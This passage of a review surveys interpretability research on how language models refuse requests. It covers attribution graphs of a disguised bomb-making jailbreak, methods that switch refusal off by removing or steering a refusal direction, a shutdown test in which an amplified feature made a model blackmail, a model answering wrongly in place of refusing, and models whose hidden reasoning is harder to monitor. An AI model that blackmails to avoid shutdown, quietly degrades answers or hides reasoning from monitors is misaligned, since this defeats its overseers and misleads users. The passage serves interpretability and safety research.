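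"Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak" (Chen and Lindsey, 2025) is the best example of what tracing can add. It appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, and examines a request for bomb-making instructions that disguised the key word but that Claude 3.5 Haiku still refused. Chen and Lindsey had meant to use this request as a baseline for a different disguise that partly worked, and they expected it to fall between that jailbreak and an undisguised request.

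The graph initially resembled those from the two earlier cases. The model recovered the disguised word, which activated features for bombs and then features for harmful requests, which led to the output "I". But the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had almost no influence. In the earlier cases, the model had refused only when it identified the request as being about making a bomb.

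If "make" played no part in the refusal, changing it to "detect" should not affect the answer. Chen and Lindsey tried this, and the model refused the harmless request too, replying as though the user had asked about creating explosives. When they asked how to detect a bomb without the disguise, the model gave ordinary safety advice, so the disguise had made it more likely to refuse.

A second graph explained the false accusation. The model had already begun a refusal, so the rest of the sentence had to name what it was refusing. The model combined the idea of a bomb with features for harmful topics to produce "creating". Two interventions supported this explanation. Strongly suppressing the features for saying "bomb" reduced those for "making" to 1% of their original strength, and the model instead declined to identify or detect individuals or groups. Suppressing the features for refusing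 removed the "making" features, and the sentence then ended with "bomb detection", which described the request.

The graph didn't show why the model had begun to refuse. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the undisguised question about detecting a bomb, which the model answered. When Chen and Lindsey ignored that feature and traced the harmful-request features further back, they found mostly error nodes. They suspect the disguise resembles jailbreaks that the model learned in training to refuse, but they found no feature for disguised text to confirm this.

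Anyone can check the discovery by comparing the model's answers to the two questions, so it doesn't depend on the graph being complete. But the graph led to that comparison. Without the graph, a test of the model's answers would have shown only that the model refused a harmful request, with no sign of a problem.

In the same note, Chen and Lindsey warn that feature labels can be misleading. Some features in the graph appeared to be specific to making bombs, which would have contradicted the argument. Those labels came from a public dataset with too narrow a range of examples. When they wrote more varied prompts, one of these features responded more strongly to a username containing "bomb" and to a request for a joke about a bomb emoji than to a question about making one. A label based on a dataset's strongest examples can therefore be too specific if the dataset has few other contexts in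 which the feature is active.

### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these describe only a small part of what the model did. There is no estimate specifically for refusals, so the several dozen recurring features are better evidence of a general pattern than the individual cases are.

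Error nodes are one reason for the failures. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malware that was written in scrambled text. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal features back to anything in the prompt. Transcoders work worst on text unlike their training data, and attempts to get around refusal often use deliberately unusual text.

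Poor reconstruction can also make a graph misleading without leaving an obvious gap in it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared scores from graphs that covered different numbers of layers. In a Llama model, the transcoders explained less than 70% of the variance in layer 3 and in layers 5 to 10, and paths through those layers diverged from the model's computation. Scores on one measure of how far a jailbreak changed the graph had a correlation of only 0.315 between the two sets of layers, and scores on another had a correlation of 0.014. The paper concludes that path-based measures depend on the quality of the transcoder in each layer.

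Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model's behaviour can depend on a feature being inactive. The clearest example is refusal for lack of knowledge. When asked which sport an unknown person plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises, and the graph traces this to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". A graph of that answer would normally omit the "can't answer" features because they are weak or inactive, and they became visible only when the researchers compared the two prompts.

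Amplifying the "known answer" features for the unknown person made the model invent a sport. But activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan did not produce a refusal, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they found only part of the mechanism. If the account is roughly right, the model declines these questions unless it recognises the subject, whereas a safety refusal needs evidence of harm.

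The size of the graphs is a further obstacle. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and it explains just one token. Researchers outside Anthropic can build graphs and run interventions with the open tool *circuit-tracer*. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by five organisations. But memory limits what such tools can handle. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which used graphs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to judge whether code was correct, kept at most 8,192 feature nodes per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. Many jailbreaks and nearly all long conversations would exceed that length.

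### Adding attention to the graph

The original method also treats attention patterns as given, so it can show that a head carried information from one token to another but not why the head attended to the source token. In one example, the model correctly answered B to a multiple-choice question. The graph linked this answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified the correct option.

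Refusal can depend on how features change attention patterns, which the graph does not show. In the partly successful jailbreak, the model began to comply and then refused when it started a new sentence. Lindsey and colleagues set the features for new sentences to zero. The model still refused, in different words, when they kept the attention patterns fixed, but it continued to comply when they let the patterns change. The most important effect of those features was therefore through attention.

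Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key at each earlier token, and attends most where the score is highest. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens and W is a matrix that belongs to the head,

score = x_qᵀ W x_k ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

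The approximation replaces each stream with a sum of feature directions v multiplied by their strengths a, and leaves out constant and error terms. Each term in the double sum shows how much a pair of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token, raises or lowers attention. In the multiple-choice example, a "correct answer" feature at the correct option increased the head's attention to that option.

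To make this work, the team used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of the cross-layer transcoder. This makes connections through the MLP blocks nonlinear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. It is also easier to explain with this method why one token gets a high score than why the others get lower ones.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied it to a subtle behaviour related to refusal, in which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. They wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user intended harm. The base model still got every question right, so the effect depended on post-training.

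The team considered three explanations, and the evidence left one, interference with attention itself. The model did not seem to have come to treat the wrong option as true, because the "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases. A later step did not seem to have reversed a correct choice either, because the heads that normally select the answer were already failing to attend to the right option. The feature pairs pointed to a cause of the interference. A feature the team calls "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative, combined with harm-detection features in the prompt to lower attention scores. In one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs.

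Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only where a subset of middle-layer heads computed their queries had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. By contrast, suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, although amplifying it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm over many layers, so suppressing one feature isn't enough.

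An accuracy of 48.1% on questions with two options is close to guessing. A model that deliberately withheld answers could have chosen the wrong option nearly every time, so the result looks more like a refusal signal disrupting the choice than a plan to deceive. The effect on the user is still much the same, since the user gets a wrong answer with no sign of a refusal.

### Predicting which features will change behaviour

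Tracing can also help with a problem found in work on SAEs, where features with convincing labels often have no effect on refusal. In the May *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) used TWERA to rank the later features that a feature connects to. Two features had nearly identical labels about the colour green, and both were active when someone asked the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The first connected to features for naming colours, and the second to features for the numerical colour codes used in web design. As these connections implied, suppressing the second did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

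They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
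| Those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing. Connections helped, but the best score was still much closer to chance than to perfect, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

An example closer to safety comes from a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could prevent this by blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Among several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model blackmail when amplified. The connections had pointed to the right feature, but the result shows only that it can cause blackmail when researchers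 amplify it.

*CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that features ranked by their influence in attribution graphs controlled refusal in Gemma-3-1B better than features ranked by activation.

### Features upstream of the refusal direction

A full graph isn't always necessary. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a report on a short research project, starts from the refusal direction and asks which earlier features would increase it. The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and took the refusal direction at layer 15. They computed the gradient g of the activation's projection onto that direction with respect to the residual stream at layer 5. Each SAE feature at layer 5, with direction dᵢ, then gets the score

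scoreᵢ = Σₜ gₜ · dᵢ

where the sum covers every token t in the prompt. A high score means that adding a little of the feature would raise the refusal signal. The connections in an attribution graph also multiply by the feature's strength, so an inactive feature always gets zero. This score doesn't, so it can find features that are absent from a prompt but would lead to a refusal if they were present.

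The researchers wrote three requests that the model answered but that seemed close to the border of refusal: how to hug someone, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. Most of the top features for each request fit a harmful reading of it. For the hug, they concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For the experiment, they included death and infectious disease, and for the payment, scams and concealment. The features with strongly negative scores for the hug concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures.

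Adding some of these features at the prompt's tokens made the model refuse, for reasons that matched the feature. It warned of a potentially dangerous pathogen when the team added the infectious-disease feature, and declined to explain how to scam people when they added the scam feature. The team did not steer the answer, so the features seem to have changed how the model interpreted the request. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal signal for the hugging request.

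A reader commented that models tend to settle on a refusal before generating reasons for it, so the stated reasons are only circumstantial evidence about the cause. The gradients and the change from answering to refusing are stronger evidence because neither depends on those reasons.

The researchers used only three prompts, all written by hand, and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They also suspect that the method would work less well on requests the model already refuses, because the refusal signal may have levelled off there, leaving only a small gradient. Averaging gradients between a harmless prompt and a harmful one, as EAP-IG does, might help. Without such a correction, the method can identify what would make the model refuse a request it now answers, but it may miss the causes of an actual refusal.

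## Finding the components that write and read the refusal direction

Researchers can also use the refusal direction as a starting point for finding components. Once they have a direction that controls refusal, they look for the earlier components that write it into the residual stream and the later ones that read it and turn it into words. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues left open which components do the writing and reading, and three studies from 2026 have begun to answer this.

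### Why a direction is a clearer target than a word

Suppose r̂ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the residual stream at the layer the direction came from. The search for writers then has to explain a single number, the coordinate z = r̂ · x. Since components only add to the stream, this number is an exact sum:

z = r̂ · x₀ + r̂ · o₁ + r̂ · o₂ + …

Here x₀ is the original token vector, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the earlier components. Suppose z averages 7 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones. If one head contributes 3 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, it directly accounts for 2.5 of the 5 units of difference.

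The score for the first word of an answer is harder to break down than the coordinate along the refusal direction. The researcher has to choose which words count as refusing, and the many layers between the components that detect harm and the output can hide a component's effect. For example, removing one of two heads that do the same job may not stop a refusal, but it will usually lower the coordinate.

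The sum counts only what each component writes directly, so it would miss an early head that acts through later ones, as Frank's gate heads do. Researchers can address this by running EAP-IG with the coordinate as its target instead of a logit. A more basic limitation is that the results depend on how well the direction represents refusal. If the direction partly represents topic, the search will also return components that detect topic. Nor will the search explain refusals that use a different direction.

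### Which blocks write the direction

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards et al., 2026) looked for the components that write the refusal direction in four chat models with between 2 and 24 billion parameters. It treated whole attention and MLP blocks as components, rather than individual heads or neurons. For each model, it used the difference-in-means direction from the layer where removing it led to the most harmful answers. In Gemma 2 2B this was the input to layer 13, which leaves 27 candidates: the token embedding and the two blocks in each of the 13 earlier layers.

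They then removed the direction from the outputs of individual blocks instead of from the whole stream. Trying every combination of 27 candidates would take about 134 million tests, so they began by intervening on all of them and dropped one at a time. In the first stage, they dropped blocks as long as the intervention kept at least 95% of its effect on the coordinate. The coordinate suits this stage because it changes smoothly and incoherent answers can't inflate it. In the second stage, they measured the rate of harmful answers and stopped when dropping another block would have lowered it by more than 5 percentage points.

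| Model | Blocks in the final set | Share of candidates | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 attention, 8 MLP | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 attention, 9 MLP | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 attention, 8 MLP | 28.6% | 100.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 attention, 7 MLP | 28.2% | 90.9% |

Intervening only on the blocks outside the set had little effect in Gemma and Phi-4-mini (1.6% and 3.3%) but a larger effect in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen (34.6%).

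Siu and colleagues call these sets sparse, which seems like an overstatement because a block contains many heads or thousands of neurons, so ten blocks are still a large part of a model. In every model, the set also includes all the MLP blocks in the last five to eight layers before the direction. The search mainly ruled out early layers and most of the attention blocks.

The blocks in the set also write only 50–63% of the direction, and the excluded blocks write the rest. Removing about half the signal was therefore enough to stop most refusals, perhaps because the model refuses only when the signal passes some threshold. The sets show where an intervention is sufficient, which is all Siu and colleagues claim for them. The blocks were also highly redundant, since dropping any single block at the start of the second stage made almost no difference.

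The choice of blocks is fairly stable. When the researchers broke ties at random, each model had 8 to 12 blocks that appeared in every version of its set. The cut-offs matter more than the paper suggests. It says the results stay within about five points at every setting, but when the first stage had to keep only 90% of the effect on the coordinate, the rate of harmful answers fell from 89% to 69% in Qwen and from 92% to 74% in Phi-4-mini. "Concentrated in the later blocks" would be a fairer description than "sparse".

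The paper also claims that the refusal direction is sparse across the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Between 51% and 54% of the coordinates carry 95% of the direction's squared length, and steering with only these keeps most of the effect. But about 55% would carry that much if the coordinates were drawn at random from a normal distribution, so the refusal direction is barely sparser than chance. As a control, the researchers rotated the direction at random and found that it stopped working. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because a random rotation produces a different direction.

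A narrower intervention can still do less damage. In Phi-4-mini, removing the direction from every earlier block lowered scores by 22 points on general knowledge and 28 on school maths. Restricting the removal to the selected blocks and about half the dimensions lowered each score by less than 2 points. The test restricted blocks and dimensions together, so it is unclear which restriction helped.

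### Attention supplies most of the contrast

In all four models, attention blocks made the largest single contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. MLP blocks tended to write towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. Several attention blocks wrote towards refusal on harmful prompts but wrote almost nothing, or against refusal, on harmless ones.

An MLP block might add 3 units along the refusal direction on harmful prompts and 2.8 on harmless ones, while an attention block adds 2 and −0.5. The MLP block adds more on harmful prompts, but it contributes only 0.2 units to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 2.5 from the attention block. Removing the direction from a block's output removes everything the block writes along it, including the part that is the same on every prompt, which could be why the selected sets consist mostly of MLP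 blocks.

The same reasoning may explain an odd result in Qwen. Two MLP blocks contributed negatively to the difference, which Siu and colleagues interpret as writing against refusal. Yet the intervention was about 10 points less successful when it left these blocks out. A block that adds 2 units on harmful prompts and 2.5 on harmless ones would produce both results.

In Qwen and Mistral, one early attention block, 7 to 10 layers further back, wrote more of the direction than many blocks closer to the layer where the researchers measured it, so later blocks must have left most of its output in place. Attention also seemed to make the key distinction in Llama 2, where six heads carried the signal at a formatting token. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) adds some support from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A direction computed from attention outputs protected these models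 against attacks, while one computed from the whole residual stream failed. That failure is hard to generalise from because whole-stream directions have worked in many other models.

### How later components read the direction

An attention head has two parts that researchers can study separately. The QK circuit, named after the head's queries and keys, determines how much the head attends to each earlier token. The OV circuit, named after its outputs and values, determines what the head copies from those tokens. The head's output at token i is

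outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at token j and W_OV is a fixed matrix. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ come from the QK circuit and add up to 1. A steering vector could therefore work by making heads attend to different tokens, or by changing what they copy.

Cheng and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. At every position in the answer where the two runs had different top next tokens, they measured the logit gap between those tokens. This measure needs no fixed list of refusal words and covers the whole answer, not only its opening. They then used EAP-IG to score each connection from the steering layer onwards.

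About 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to carry 85% of the steering effect. Even at 8%, the circuit in Qwen has about 16,100 connections, far too many for a person to interpret one by one.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma and Llama with two other steering vectors. They trained one to make the model predict the desired answers and the other to make it prefer those answers to undesired ones. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits overlapped heavily. A larger circuit for one vector contained about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others.

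This suggests that later components respond to something the vectors share and not to much of the rest. However, the vectors were not independent, because the researchers steered the model with the difference-in-means vector to get compliant answers to harmful prompts for training. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the training data.

To separate the two parts of attention, they saved the attention weights from a run without steering and used them in the steered run. They did the same for what the heads copy. Two further tests removed only the steering vector's direct effect on heads or on MLP blocks, leaving its indirect effects through other components.

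| What the test removed | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights (QK) | 8.83% |
| Changes in what heads copy (OV) | 64.00% |
| Direct effect of the vector on what heads copy | 47.00% |
| Direct effect of the vector on MLP blocks | 45.17% |

Changes in attention weights mattered little in any of the models, with losses between 3% and 15%. A short calculation shows one reason. If s is the steering vector, and the researcher adds it at every token, then leaving aside normalisation,

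Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV (xⱼ + s) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ + W_OV s

Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, steering at every token adds the same term, W_OV s, to the head's output wherever it attends. This partly explains why attention weights played a small role. In an ordinary refusal, the signal may be strong at only a few tokens, and then a head has to attend to those tokens to pass it on. Researchers at Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affected its refusals mainly by changing attention. Cheng and colleagues' result is good evidence about steering but provides little evidence about the role of attention weights in ordinary refusals.

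To interpret what each head does with the steering vector s, Cheng and colleagues converted W_OV s into scores for words in the vocabulary. For one head in Gemma, the top words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", although converting the steering vector itself gave no recognisable theme. Another head worked against the steering. The researchers picked these words from longer lists that also contained unrelated fragments, so the labels are only suggestive. About half of the strongest connections led into MLP blocks, which the researchers did not study in detail.

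Suppressing refusal and producing it also seem to depend on the vector in different ways. Cheng and colleagues set all but 9 of the 3,072 numbers in Llama's difference-in-means vector to zero. The reduced vector still suppressed most refusals of harmful requests, but it could no longer make the model refuse harmless ones. The model answered 95.5% of harmless requests with the reduced vector, compared with 3% with the full vector.

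### Tracing refusal on both sides of the direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, searched on both sides of a direction in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They call the connections that produce the coordinate a reconstruction circuit and those that carry its effect to the output a transmission circuit. Besides faithfulness, they measured

necessity = (clean score − score without the circuit) / (clean score − corrupted score)

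which is 1 if removing the circuit does as much damage as the full corruption.

The refusal experiment used the difference-in-means direction at layer 15. The clean run was a harmful prompt, and the corrupted run was the same prompt with the direction removed at every layer. The target was the layer 15 coordinate along this direction, summed over all prompt tokens. A connected circuit of 699 out of 260,956 connections (0.27%) had 98.8% faithfulness and 93.9% necessity on prompts not used to find it.

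They then tested whether damaging earlier connections stops refusal by changing the coordinate or by changing something else. They used a larger set, the 3,000 connections with the highest scores. Replacing these with their corrupted values lowered the log-odds of a refusing first word from 4.94 to −9.73, or its probability from over 99% to less than 0.01%. Replacing random sets of the same size barely changed the log-odds.

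With the damage still in place, they set just the layer 15 coordinate back to its normal value at each prompt token. The log-odds rose to 4.10. The share of the loss that this recovered is

(4.10 + 9.73) / (4.94 + 9.73) = 0.94

or 94.2% with unrounded figures. Nearly all of the damage had therefore passed through one number per token. This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction, because the restored value is the one the model had produced itself.

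The result is less surprising given how the researchers created the damage. They took the corrupted values from a run without the direction, and had selected the connections for their effect on the coordinate, so most of the damage was probably in the coordinate. They describe the finding as specific to this circuit and to the first word of the answer, and do not conclude that all refusal is one-dimensional.

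The contrast also contained no harmless prompts, so a component that writes the same amount of the direction on every prompt, as many MLP blocks seem to, would count as part of the reconstruction circuit. The 699 connections show how the model rebuilds the coordinate after its removal, but not how it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

To study transmission, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered against refusal at every token and compared steered with unsteered runs, much as Cheng and colleagues had. A circuit of 8,000 connections, 4.1% of those available, had a faithfulness of 87%. Full steering reduced refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%. Refusals fell to 9.4% when steering could act only through this circuit, and did not fall when it could act only through a random circuit of the same size. Blocking the selected circuit completely cancelled the effect of steering.

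They also checked whether splitting the search at the direction gives a better circuit than searching from input to output. Both searches used the same corruption and refusal score to make the comparison fair. The two-stage circuit combined the 699 connections before layer 15 with 10,000 connections after it. The researchers found those 10,000 separately from the transmission circuit.

| Circuit | Connections | Faithfulness |
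|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 10,699 | 85.6% |
| Direct, same size | 10,699 | 71.1% |
| Direct, connected to the input | 21,605 | 86.5% |

The direct search needed about twice as many connections to match the two-stage circuit. In full answers, the model refused 98.4% of harmful prompts normally and 31.3% with the refusal direction removed. It refused 90.6% with only the two-stage circuit intact, compared with 51.6% with only the direct circuit of the same size.

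This supports the idea that the direction is a clearer target than the final token, at least for this contrast. The corruption removed the direction, which may favour a search organised around it. The second stage also received the first stage's whole layer 15 activation, so the result doesn't show that the coordinate alone is enough to connect the two stages.

### Sycophancy as a contrasting case

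Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even at the expense of accuracy. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied it in the same model with pairs of instructions, one encouraging sycophancy and the other discouraging it. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

The prompt direction is computed from activations at the end of the prompt, and the response direction from average activations during the answer. Steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in scores between the two instructions, and steering with the response direction closed 21.0%. Using both closed 74.9%, so their effects hardly overlapped.

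The effect of steering with the response direction travelled through a circuit of 2,998 connections, 4.3% of those available. The circuit had a faithfulness of 91.6%. Full steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through the circuit alone lowered it to 39.4.

Finding what produces the directions was much harder. A connected circuit for the prompt direction needed 16,451 connections to pass the 85% threshold, over 20 times as many as for refusal. For the response direction, the largest circuit tested had 14,656 connections and reached only 77.1%.

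One likely reason is that the response direction carries only part of what makes the model sycophantic. To measure that part, the researchers took runs with the sycophantic instruction and replaced some of the layer 20 activation with values from the paired run. They then checked how far the model's preference for a sycophantic answer over a normal one fell:

- Replacing only the coordinate along the response direction removed 29.7% of the preference caused by the instruction.
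- Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%.
- Replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%.

The direction therefore has an effect, but the rest of the activation matters more. A researcher who looked only at steering and the transmission circuit would have missed this.

The sycophancy and refusal results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers removed the coordinate altogether for refusal but replaced it with its value under the opposite instruction for sycophancy. They also ran some searches on the natural contrast between the two sycophancy instructions, which produced far larger circuits. One with 9,776 connections was necessary for sycophancy but had a faithfulness of only 16.9%, and even one with 99,979 connections reached 76.8%. They ran no equivalent search with harmful and harmless prompts, so refusal might also look less compact under a natural contrast.

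The connections identified for a single behaviour can differ greatly depending on the contrast and target chosen. Removing 50 connections chosen with the natural instructions lowered the average sycophancy score from 80 to 46, while removing a random set lowered it to 72. Yet those 50 connections reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore report the contrast, target and behavioural test alongside each circuit.

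### Circuits that carry steering

Their main warning is that the circuit that carries the effect of steering may not be the one that produces the behaviour without steering. The 8,000 connections in the refusal study explain how an added vector changes the answer. The unsteered model might refuse through some of the same connections, or through others. Cheng and colleagues' circuits have the same limitation, because every comparison was between a steered and an unsteered run.

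Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an intervention can use a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose an activation has two parts, a and b. Part a is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later component reads it. Part b would cause a refusal, but it is 0 on every prompt. Copying the whole activation from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless prompt changes only a, so the model still answers.

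Suppose a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The harmless activation becomes (0.5, 0.5), which activates b and can produce a refusal. This direction separates the two kinds of prompt and controls the output, but the model never uses it to refuse.

A difference-in-means direction is less prone to this problem. In the example it would be (1, 0), because b never varies and so cancels in the subtraction. Training can find the diagonal direction because it rewards any vector with the desired effect. This is a reason for caution about trained refusal directions, including the two that Cheng and colleagues used and those that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

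Even a small intervention can have the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that copying one component of the difference between two activations never moves the activation further than copying the whole difference. In the example, the misleading edit has a length of 0.71, while the harmless full edit has a length of 1.

Steering can also be far larger than the natural changes in a model's activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied changing verbs from the present to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They used vectors averaged from the outputs of selected attention heads. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying in the natural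 activation at the same layer also had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at all the remaining layers. The researchers chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, and neither involved refusal, so the numbers may not apply to refusal.

Shih and colleagues also describe better evidence. They trained models to keep track of a changing state, edited the stored state at one token, and checked whether the model applied the next step to the edited value. It did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another. When they changed the next step, the result changed to match, so the edit had altered something the model computes with rather than simply pushing it towards a particular answer.

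The closest equivalent for refusal is Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm as well as its refusals. Combining this test with a circuit search could show whether the same connections carry the harm signal in both tasks, but no one has yet done this.

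## Choosing the level of analysis for a given question

Directions, sparse features and circuits require very different amounts of time and compute. Selecting a refusal direction takes about an hour even for a large model, whereas building an attribution graph requires a trained transcoder. Researchers have disagreed about which to start with, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed their approach since 2024.

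### The case for representations

In 2023, Zou and colleagues argued that studying representations may be a more productive way to use a model's internals than studying circuits, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Arditi and colleagues thought their results in that paper reinforced this argument.

One of Zou and colleagues' experiments shows both the strength of this approach and its limit. They computed harmfulness directions in Vicuna 13B from pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The directions classified requests accurately, even when the researchers appended jailbreak strings that made the model refuse less often, which makes them useful for monitoring. The team could also make the model more robust by amplifying the harmfulness signal where it was weak. But a signal that stays the same while refusals fall can't explain why they fall. Researchers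 have to study what happens between the signal and the answer to explain that.

### Simple methods first

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress had been disappointing. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long written reasoning and tool use. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

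The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are concrete problems on today's models whose solution would be a sign of progress on a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, one proxy task is to train a model to have a hidden aim and ask researchers who don't know what it is to find it. Predicting the effect of an intervention also counts, such as predicting that removing the refusal direction will stop refusals. The team recommends trying prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering first, and using more complicated tools only if these fail.

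The team's work on SAEs was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error and learned little about whether SAEs were useful until it tried them on practical tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, makes the same distinction as Peng and colleagues between discovering unexpected concepts, where SAEs do well, and handling known ones, where simpler methods work better.

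The Google DeepMind team can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, and wants it to continue as one approach among several. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but accept that such research might produce the most important discoveries. One commenter defended undirected research by arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team answers that most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next researcher to join the field will probably contribute more by being practical.

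### Tracing from the bottom up

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, makes the case for working upwards from a model's parts. The best argument for this approach is that it can find mechanisms nobody thought to look for. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, while changing them at other positions had no effect. A researcher using a steering vector could have confirmed that the model planned its rhyme, but only after suspecting it and knowing where to intervene.

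Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may not have captured these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The researchers describe their cases as existence proofs.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's team had moved closer to DeepMind's position. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction. Its practical aims are to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. This shift is more about which problems to work on than whether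 to study features or circuits, and finding root causes will often require some account of mechanism.

The teams' reasons still differ on how long the simplest methods will keep working. DeepMind's advice relies partly on reading what a model writes as it reasons. Lindsey worries that this will reveal less as models improve, and cites two company reports. Anthropic reported in a system card (the safety report it publishes with a model) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, researchers will have to use activations to answer questions that they can now answer by reading a model's reasoning.

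### Matching the method to the question

The right starting point depends mainly on whether the researcher already has a hypothesis and on what they want to do with the answer.

| Question | Start from | Hypothesis needed first? | Cost | Minimum causal test | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to detect or change a known behaviour | A direction | Yes | Low | Add and subtract the direction, and compare with random directions of the same length | The direction affects only the concept in its label |
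| Why a model did something unexpected | Its written reasoning, then features and attribution graphs | No | Low for reading, high for training transcoders | Change the suspected cause and check that the behaviour changes as predicted | The first cause found is the only one |
| Which weights to edit | A circuit of neurons or similar units | Yes | Moderate, but only once | Make the same edit to weights chosen without the circuit | A successful edit shows where the model makes its decision |
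| Whether a model is safe | Several units | Partly | High | Have auditors search models with planted faults, then suppress the suspected causes | A search that finds nothing shows that nothing is there |

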